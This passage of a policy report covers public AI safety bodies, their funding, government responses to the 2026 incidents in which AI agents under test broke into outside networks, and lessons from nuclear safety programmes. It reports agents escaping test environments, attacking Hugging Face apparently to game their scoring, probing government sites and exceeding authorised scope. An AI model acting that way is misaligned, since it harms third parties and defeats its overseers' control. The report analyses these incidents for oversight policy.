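On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House didn't answer Associated Press's questions about the centre.

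Critics fear that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration increasingly treats model safety as a security matter that calls for secrecy and presidential discretion. He wants officials to explain such important decisions in public. An informal arrangement makes this harder because outsiders can't easily tell who changed or ignored a finding.

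Others reply that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support this, since the president listened to the people who decided what happened to Anthropic's models and mostly didn't listen to the testers. But the critics can point out that the White House had already used its influence over the centre to remove Burns.

Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government, yet the institute has a larger budget and publishes findings that may embarrass developers, such as the Mythos Preview results. A connection to political leaders therefore doesn't by itself make a testing body weak or silent. The worry about independence would be less serious if the American centre resumed publishing from inside the White House, including reports that companies disliked.

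Congress could give the centre a more secure position. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that current House rules allow. A broader draft would authorise $100 million. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to another department, such as Energy or Defense, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Department of Defense could offer money and secure facilities, but it is one of the largest customers for the models.

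### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the most important testing role to an intelligence agency. He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the version he signed was narrower, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government networks and infrastructure against cyberattacks.

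Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify.

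Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may also help officials choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. But in the same month, the government blocked Anthropic's models and told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, so developers might reasonably doubt that they were free to refuse.

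NIST, the parent body of the civilian centre, has only a consulting role. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps write the tests and decides who has passed. If the NSA made a technical mistake, no qualified outsider could catch it. The memo proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, run the tests while the NSA keeps the final decision. It estimates that this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The lowest of these figures, $20 million, is twice the civilian centre's annual appropriation.

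The memo's proposal would make the tests more reliable, but they would still mainly measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. For example, the testers might tell a model to break into a practice network and record how far it gets. A high score is not a sign of misalignment, because the model is following instructions. In an alignment test, the testers give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to cheat, deceive or exceed its authority, then record how often it does so.

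The NSA's cyber threshold would cover a highly capable hacking model even if it always followed its instructions, but would miss a less capable one that lied about unfinished work. Capability still matters for alignment because it affects how much damage a misaligned model could do. Officials could reasonably use the threshold to choose which models need the most thorough alignment tests, but the order does not require them to run those tests.

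Capability tests and alignment tests also need different conditions. To find out the most a model can do, testers may encourage it, switch off its safeguards and tell it that it is being tested. Any of these could spoil an alignment test, which has to resemble normal use closely enough that the model behaves as it usually would.

Capability tests can still reveal misbehaviour if somebody reads the full record. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that when it ran one cyber challenge 122 times, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. A score for solving the challenge would not have shown this. Similarly, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that an agent's final flight booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

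The NSA could look for such behaviour in its own records, and the order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the process is classified, so alignment researchers outside government may never learn about a fault that NSA testers noticed. The Congressional Research Service regards the order as part of a shift from AI safety (it gives alignment as an example) to AI security. The June order covers models that developers are about to release. Trump's memorandum three days later covers models that national security agencies adopt, and told the agencies to make sure those models are steerable and controllable.

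### American research grants

American agencies have also funded relevant research, but the total depends on what counts as alignment. In 2018, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the AI Next campaign, with more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes. Its aims included making AI more robust and easier to explain, but it also funded many other kinds of AI research, so counting the whole sum as alignment funding would be misleading. The White House's AI Action Plan later recommended a DARPA programme much closer to alignment, but didn't specify a budget.

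Research on robustness often has a different purpose from alignment research. DARPA's GARD programme, for example, developed defences against inputs an enemy designs to fool a model, such as a pattern that makes a camera system misidentify a vehicle. These defences can make a model more reliable without changing the objective it has learned.

The TrojAI programme comes closer. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, started it to develop ways to detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. A trigger sets off the behaviour, as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment. The same methods might help to find a wrong objective that arose by accident, although an accidental fault may not have a clear trigger.

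The National Science Foundation's clearest contribution is its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which awarded $10.9 million in 2023 with help from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. The programme covered many kinds of machine-learning systems, including ones very different from frontier models. A strict count of American public spending on alignment would include some of these grants and perhaps TrojAI. Defining alignment more loosely could add much of DARPA's research on reliability and make the total many times larger.

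### China's safety bodies

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. In February 2025 several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The members do much of their work under their own names, so China has no single budget to compare with Britain's or America's.

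Some of their published research concerns loss of control. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The researchers sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached the red zone. Most models were in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some models trained to reason at length were in the yellow.

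A Chinese state-backed laboratory tested models for some of the same dangers as the British institute. Those models are now old, and the tests don't show that Chinese officials would delay a model because of the results. Still, the work is evidence against any assumption by American officials that China ignores the risk of losing control of AI.

### Public money beside company spending

The table compares the main public sums with an estimate of company spending. The last figure comes from Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, who told the House of Lords that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026.

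| Spender or fund | Sum | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million | Each year | Testing and research on all its subjects |
| UK AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round | Alignment research, partly with company and charity money |
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Each year | Testing and standards |
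| National Science Foundation programme | $10.9 million | 2023 awards | Safe machine-learning systems |
| Leading AI companies | About £500 billion | 2026 | All AI spending |

Based on Dixon's figure, the companies spend about £7,600 on AI for every £1 in UK AISI's budget. That comparison exaggerates the gap in safety work, because company spending includes data centres and chips, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it goes to alignment. Staff numbers are a fairer comparison. Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at four frontier companies. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, more than a quarter as many, although neither figure covers only alignment.

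A small public body can therefore contribute a good deal to testing and to the supply of researchers, but much less to experiments that require training a frontier model, because these need the resources of the companies it tests.

### Whether security paid for alignment

Concern about security has probably helped alignment research get funding in Britain. The UK government says its research plans to 2029–30 include £240 million for the institute, which is £60 million a year if it covers four years. The additional £120 million announced in October 2026 would raise the average to £90 million a year if it covered the same period.

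Ministers justified the new money mostly on security grounds. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed it alongside £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for cyber defence. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to fears of AI-assisted hacking and to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests. A break-in by an AI agent is both a cyberattack and a failure of control, so the institute could ask for money on either ground.

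The same overlap could work against alignment. If ministers mainly fear hackers, the institute may have to spend the new money on testing models' hacking skills. The Treasury's description of the £120 million mentions capabilities, risks and technical standards but sets no minimum for alignment spending. The government also hasn't promised another round of the Alignment Project.

In the United States, the focus on security has led the government to give a larger role to a process that tests only for cyber capability than to the civilian centre, which has remained small. Security may not be the main cause, however, because the administration also opposed regulation and distrusted Anthropic, and either could have weakened the centre whatever it was called. Biden's agreements with developers also hadn't provided for public results.

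The British and American governments both now describe this work as security. Kyle's definition of security included danger from the models themselves, so British alignment researchers could ask for money from the security budget without misrepresenting their work. The threshold in Trump's order, however, depends entirely on how well a model can hack.

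## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Until then, anyone who wanted officials to give alignment more priority had to rely mostly on laboratory experiments and forecasts. The break-ins gave companies, the White House, Congress and the Pentagon the same evidence at about the same time, so their reactions can be compared.

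### What the agents did

On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. About a week later the company acknowledged three more targets, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models under test had gained access to outside organisations without permission. Agents also entered an Australian government portal, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites.

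The attack on Hugging Face was a fairly clear alignment failure, because OpenAI had not intended the agents to attack another company. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. The Anadolu Agency reported that they happened in misconfigured evaluations. An agent told to attack a practice target may still be following its instructions if a setup mistake leads it to a real company. The Canadian developer Cohere reported a similarly unclear case. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), a Chinese-developed Qwen model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation during testing. The attempt could reflect a wrong objective, a function that somebody planted, or an ordinary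 software setting.

The difference affects what a good response would be, because better-isolated test computers would prevent many break-ins of this kind but wouldn't change what any model had learned to pursue.

### The responses by date

| Date in 2026 | Response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Proposed |
| August | White House and companies settle a review of closed models before release | Voluntary, details unpublished |
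| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Over |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause in riskier training | Training pause lasted several weeks |
| September | United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | Training to resume once OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
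| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| 1 October | Senate bill on liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 120 days to report |
| 7 October | Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI | Outline |
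| 8 October | Press reports a Senate bill on Pentagon oversight of AI suppliers | Proposed |
| 10 November | House bill for compulsory reviews by the National Security Agency | In committee |
| November | Unsigned framework based on nuclear and weapons oversight | Outline |

Australia's response included a parliamentary inquiry, but Australians have no vote on how Washington regulates the companies that build such agents.

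### What the companies stopped

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it paused other tool-using work on its most capable models, including training and evaluation. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

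OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour is the strongest evidence that a developer gave alignment more priority. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By contrast, the White House delayed GPT-5.6 in June over concerns about misuse.

These decisions don't show what companies would do without government pressure. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. A company trying to keep a contract might pause partly to reassure the government. The public also depends largely on the companies' own accounts of what they stopped.

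Company leaders Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk also called for a coordinated slowdown, and AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September. A government could have organised or required such a slowdown, which no company could provide alone. However, Trump said the same day that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

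### The White House

The White House's August review was only partly a response to the break-ins, because Trump's June executive order had already called for it. The 1 August deadline passed without a public announcement, and officials then met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to finish the review.

The Standard reports that the process covers only closed models, which developers keep under tight control. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are exempt, probably to help American companies compete with China. This is a serious gap for alignment because if an open model turns out to have a wrong objective, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

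The White House didn't plan to publish the details of its framework for testing AI models, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that they were still unpublished after it finalised the framework in August. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a list of the hacking skills that officials worry about could help attackers. The columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He thinks the real purpose of early access is to give the government a head start on new capabilities that could be useful for cyberattack and defence. If he is right, the review does more for the government's own capabilities than for alignment.

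Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that the United States still had no predictable process, set out in law, for evaluating the security of frontier models. Without such a law, officials may change the rules of a review, which makes it hard for companies to plan, and a future administration could stop holding reviews.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. IANS, an Indian news agency, says the one-page accord calls for each company to keep its own controls and safety team, have independent experts audit or evaluate its work, and have a board committee track whether problems get fixed. The board committee could matter most for alignment, because testers often find faults that nobody has a duty to correct. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding",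 and the government can't enforce it.

The agreement with China came during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. It provides for a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments had already resumed official AI talks in May, after a break that began in 2024, so the July break-ins can't be the only reason for the agreement. The channel doesn't make another escape less likely, but it could reduce the danger of a race. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation.

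On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its mission is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its three vice-chairs, called Claude a threat to the defence supply chain. Hegseth, who is also a member, told his staff that moving slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment.

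According to press accounts, the charter gives the group a broader task than that mission suggests. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The group's report must also cover standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

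Compulsory reporting would be a real gain, because officials now learn about many failures only if a company chooses to disclose them. But according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials said the group would leave the main job of managing risk to industry, and the charter asks for improvements under existing powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said that people at the AI companies "have to accept responsibility", according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He also criticised industry leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist.

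### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed stronger measures than the White House did, but Congress had passed no general safeguards by late November. The "kill switch" bill appeared two days after OpenAI's confirmation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. In September, Senate negotiators from both parties discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send in government auditors. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

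Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to take another approach, making both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Liability would give companies a reason to prevent any misbehaviour that could lead to a break-in, including kinds that government testers had not thought to look for. It would work less well for faults that caused no traceable damage.

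The bill most directly about military use comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, it would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. These contractors would have to disclose who has access to a model's weights and training, any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to certify, at least every 90 days, that this information was still accurate and complete.

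Because it covers unprompted actions, the bill addresses alignment much more directly than the contracts that the Pentagon has released. However, it treats alignment as less urgent than theft. Contractors would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report worrying behaviour, starting only when they discover that it was material, and companies might put off making that judgement. The reports could persuade officials to withdraw a model, but the published summary includes no duty to do so.

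The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. This threshold might miss the companies the senators have in mind if the rules count the money committed instead of the deal's ceiling. The 2025 awards had ceilings of up to $200 million each, but the department initially committed less than $2 million to OpenAI.

The two sponsors of the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act gave different reasons for it. Banks wants to stop insider threats and keep America's advantage over its adversaries. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is moving towards deployment without "commonsense guardrails". The title reflects only Banks's concern, but an official worried mainly about espionage can support the same reporting rules as one worried mainly about a model's behaviour.

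A House bill by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the government more power but have it check for fewer risks. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. They could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The agency would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review isn't mainly designed to find misbehaviour by the models, though reviewers might notice it because developers would also hand over their own safety test results.

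Two outlines from the autumn explicitly address loss of control. One is Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. It would require developers to report incidents in which they lost control of autonomous agents, and it would have federal standards cover agents that escape secure test environments, as had just happened at OpenAI.

The November document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), carries no author's or sponsor's name, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. It borrows three methods from older dangerous technologies:

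- Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test them against real incidents.
- Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and would check safeguards during development.
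- AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would undergo independent testing before deployment, like a new weapon. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, and could face penalties for knowingly hiding them.

The proposal for military testing contradicts the idea that treating AI as a weapon means caring less about safety. Armed forces test weapons heavily because a faulty one can kill its own users. If the Pentagon tested an AI agent the way it tests weapons, the agent would face more checks before use than Hegseth's memorandum requires.

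The nuclear comparison is weaker because engineers can measure how much radioactive material a building contains, but no one has a comparable measure of how likely a model is to pursue a wrong objective. Examiners could begin with simpler facts, such as whether a model had ever left its test environment. The outline also doesn't specify whether examiners could stop a training run or only observe problems.

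Prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions with help from contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

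Trump could still veto any of these bills. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. In November much of the pressure on the annual defence bill concerned chip exports to China, an issue on which the parties can agree more easily. Crowell & Moring also expected chip restrictions to have a chance of passing before the new members arrived (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

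### The Pentagon as a customer

It is unclear whether the break-ins led any defence customer to buy different models, test them more thoroughly or deploy them more slowly. The accord binds companies only morally, the task force has yet to report, and the Banks–Gillibrand bill isn't law, so none of them forced the Pentagon to change. The Pentagon may still have changed its practices without announcing it, especially on classified networks.

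The closest known change is the Pentagon's September instruction on AI-generated code. It came two months after the Hugging Face attack, but no public evidence connects the two. The instruction also covers code written by models, whereas the break-ins involved actions that agents took on their own.

The accord does not cover many of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Vincent lists eight companies that reached agreements in May to work on classified networks. Of these, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection AI did not sign the accord. Anthropic signed it, although the Pentagon was excluding the company as a supply-chain risk.

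OpenAI's caution may have slightly slowed the armed forces' adoption of new models. Hegseth's order requires new models to be fielded within 30 days of public release, so the deadline doesn't apply to a model whose release is shelved. In their Pentagon contracts, however, the companies promise access to their best models, and officials might ask for one that is never publicly released.

### A security breach or a failure of control

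An agent that enters another company's network looks much like a hacker, and national security officials know how to respond to hackers. Some evidence suggests this resemblance made them take loss of control more seriously. The new task force, led by an intelligence chief, will review how the government learns of breaches. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models because of cyber and other security risks.

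However, Trump had given the National Security Agency an important role in evaluating models in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. The agencies' interest in models' capabilities therefore doesn't show that they had become more worried about models acting unasked.

Treating AI incidents as a security problem can also obscure the difference between a model that does what its user wants and one that acts against its developer's intentions. In November, Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton about AI-enabled cyber threats. Their examples included AI finding flaws in PHP, a programming language, and "rogue AI" disrupting banking services. A model that finds a flaw for a researcher may be doing what its user wants. The senators asked for defensive tools and security standards for autonomous agents. These could limit the damage in both kinds of case,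 but they wouldn't help a developer find out why an agent had acted against the developer's intentions.

There is stronger evidence that the White House put American leadership first. Before the accord, Trump warned against restrictions that might make America "second to China". On the day the companies signed it, he said the country had a very big lead and would keep it. Clayton argued that being first would help America deal with AI's risks. That could be true if the government used the country's lead to give researchers more time, but in September the heads of leading companies asked for a coordinated slowdown, while Trump preferred voluntary oversight.

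Comparing how fast companies and governments acted would be unfair to governments, because a chief executive can stop a training run in a day, while Congress needs months to pass a law. The White House can also move quickly, however, and in June it restricted Anthropic's models and held back GPT-5.6 without a new law.

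## What earlier state-run programmes did about safety

The response to the 2026 break-ins has lasted only a few months, too short a time to show whether officials will stay interested in a danger after news coverage fades. Governments ran other dangerous technical programmes for decades, and those records show how safety was treated over time. That depended largely on who could stop the work, who could check it from outside, and what officials believed their rivals were doing.

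### The Manhattan Project

Advocates of a national AI project often take the Manhattan Project as their model because it was fast. Its scientists also had to consider whether a working bomb might kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to react with each other. The energy they released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

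Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, dismissed the idea at once. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was more worried. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes his reported remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

The reaction can spread only if the rate at which nuclear reactions release energy in a mass of hot air, G, is greater than the rate at which the air loses energy as radiation, L. The ratio L/G is therefore a safety factor, and as long as it stays above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

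Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602, after the United States had tested one atomic bomb and dropped two on Japan. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the assumption that made ignition most likely. The ratio still stayed above 1. It fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, but reaching those would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration. They concluded that a self-spreading reaction was unlikely, but called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

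Here a secret military project took an extreme danger seriously. The scientists had a strong reason to, since they would have died with everyone else. But nobody outside the project checked their work. Because the answer was reassuring, nobody knows whether the army would have stopped if the ratio had come out close to 1. The project was less careful about smaller dangers to other people. The army did not warn people living near the first test site in New Mexico, and afterwards it told the press that an ammunition store had exploded.

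The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) describes the letters that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt from August 1939, which pointed to a German nuclear physicist with close links to his government. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project continued and tested its first bomb on 16 July. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the original reason for the project no longer applied.

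By 1945 the project was therefore far ahead of the rival that had prompted it, but its leaders didn't slow down. The war against Japan was still killing large numbers of people, which gave them another reason to hurry, and they didn't think that slowing down would remove a danger to the world. Even so, the case is a warning for anyone who expects a government to pause an AI project once it is safely ahead, since officials may find a new purpose for the project before they consider a pause.

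### American nuclear weapons

After the war, the main safety problem was keeping thousands of finished bombs from exploding by accident. In most designs, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a plutonium core and must go off on all sides at once to compress it properly. A crash or fire could set off the explosive at one point, which would at least scatter plutonium and could cause a nuclear explosion.

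Three B-52 bomber accidents showed that the danger was real. In January 1961 one broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb went through most of its arming steps on the way down, and a government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground, spreading plutonium over the area. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the ice. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air that year.

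In March and April 1968, the chairman of the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission set numerical limits on the probability of an unintended nuclear detonation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them. If the high explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The weapon's design must meet this one-point safety standard without a separate safety device. For detonation caused by faulty parts, the limit is one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. Across a stockpile of 20,000 weapons, the one-in-a-billion limit adds up to a chance of about one in 50,000.

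The dates suggest that the Thule crash hastened these limits, although the reprinted letters give no reason for them.

In 1972 engineers at Sandia, one of the government's weapons laboratories, developed a way to meet the limit for electrical faults. They isolated a bomb's firing circuits behind two switches called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters a code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would on a real flight. A third part, the weak link, is meant to fail early in a fire and leave the bomb dead. Tests gave confidence that each strong link would wrongly let power through less than once in a thousand accidents, so the chance that both would is

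1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the two links fail independently. If some kind of fire made both fail once in every 10,000 accidents, the weapon would miss the standard by a factor of 100. The CNAS advice to check one AI model with another built separately also depends on the two failing independently.

Another worry was that somebody might use a weapon without permission. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by very few Americans. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked them because in a war a lock might jam or a code might not arrive. The air force came to use them widely, but the navy did not put them on its submarine missiles. In 1990 a submarine crew could still physically launch without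 a code from outside, though it had no authority to do so.

### Why known fixes waited

*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), the report of a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell, contains the best evidence on how the armed forces weighed safety against performance. The panel found that Cold War weapons programmes gave safety less urgency than military requirements such as range and explosive power. An earlier presidential task group had called it "distressing" that officials knew in 1973 how to make the stockpile safer but only began modifying weapons in 1984. At the start of 1990, only about half the stockpile had the strong-link system.

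Progress on safer explosives was slower still. Ordinary high explosive may detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while "insensitive" high explosive needs an impact of at least 1,200 miles an hour. Insensitive explosive could have prevented the contamination at Palomares, and in 1978 a Senate committee strongly recommended it for all future weapons. By 1990 a quarter of the stockpile used it. It holds about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so weapons that use it are heavier.

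The navy's Trident II missile shows how little a safer design could reduce military performance. In 1983 officials chose the ordinary explosive for its warhead. According to the House Armed Services Committee, using the safer one would have required carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps a tenth of the missile's range, or modestly reducing each warhead's power. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent. The navy judged, with some reason, that the extra safety would be slight, because it handled its missiles at isolated bases and kept them at sea. But the decision left the warheads packed around a rocket motor that could detonate, and seven years later the panel still lacked the data for a credible estimate of the risk.

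The panel also explained why internal reviewers hadn't forced a decision. Two groups reviewed each weapon's safety, and the service that would use the weapon always chaired both. Most members reported to that service, so an officer who raised a serious objection might damage his career. A one-star rear admiral led a newer safety committee, though some of its other members had two stars.

Publicity brought action on a nuclear weapons risk faster than internal reviewers had. Specialists had warned since 1974 that a fire on an alert bomber could scatter plutonium from its SRAM-A missiles, or even set off a nuclear explosion. At a Senate hearing in May 1990, Energy Department officials insisted that the weapons were safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The defence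 secretary took the missiles off alert bombers the following month. The hearing succeeded by giving the laboratory directors, who worked for the programme, a place to speak publicly.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains much of the delay, and it also put pressure on the factories that made the weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reported that a House investigation in the late 1980s blamed the Reagan administration's weapons build-up for a "failed safety program". Safety became easier to achieve when the Cold War ended. Later in the 1990s, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, found that most of the panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the government had retired the weapons in question.

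Competition inside the American programme was more useful. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, designed warheads separately, and the panel thought it extremely important to keep both. It wanted each to lead a "red team" that looked for dangers in the other's designs and could go directly to the secretaries of defence and energy if the designers would not listen. In any dispute, the burden would be on the designers to show that a weapon was safe. This suggests that a government can own a whole programme and still keep rival experts within it. A centralised AI project with auditors inside it, as some have proposed, would get part of this benefit, but an auditor who has never built a frontier model would be a weaker critic than a competing laboratory.

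### Submarines after the Thresher

The navy chose range over a safer explosive for its missiles, but it was much stricter about the submarines that carried them. On 10 April 1963 the Thresher, an attack submarine of the navy's newest and most advanced type, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the navy thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. In this account, salt water then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

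The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this type. At its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method. Fourteen percent were below standard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all, but the shipyard had done the inspections on the understanding that they wouldn't delay the vessel.

The navy restricted all its submarines to shallower depths at once and within two months set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine return to the surface. Three separate offices share the authority:

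- Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and must also follow the safety rules.
- Technical experts set the standards and are the only people who can approve an exception.
- A safety office audits the shipyards, the contractors and the navy's own headquarters.

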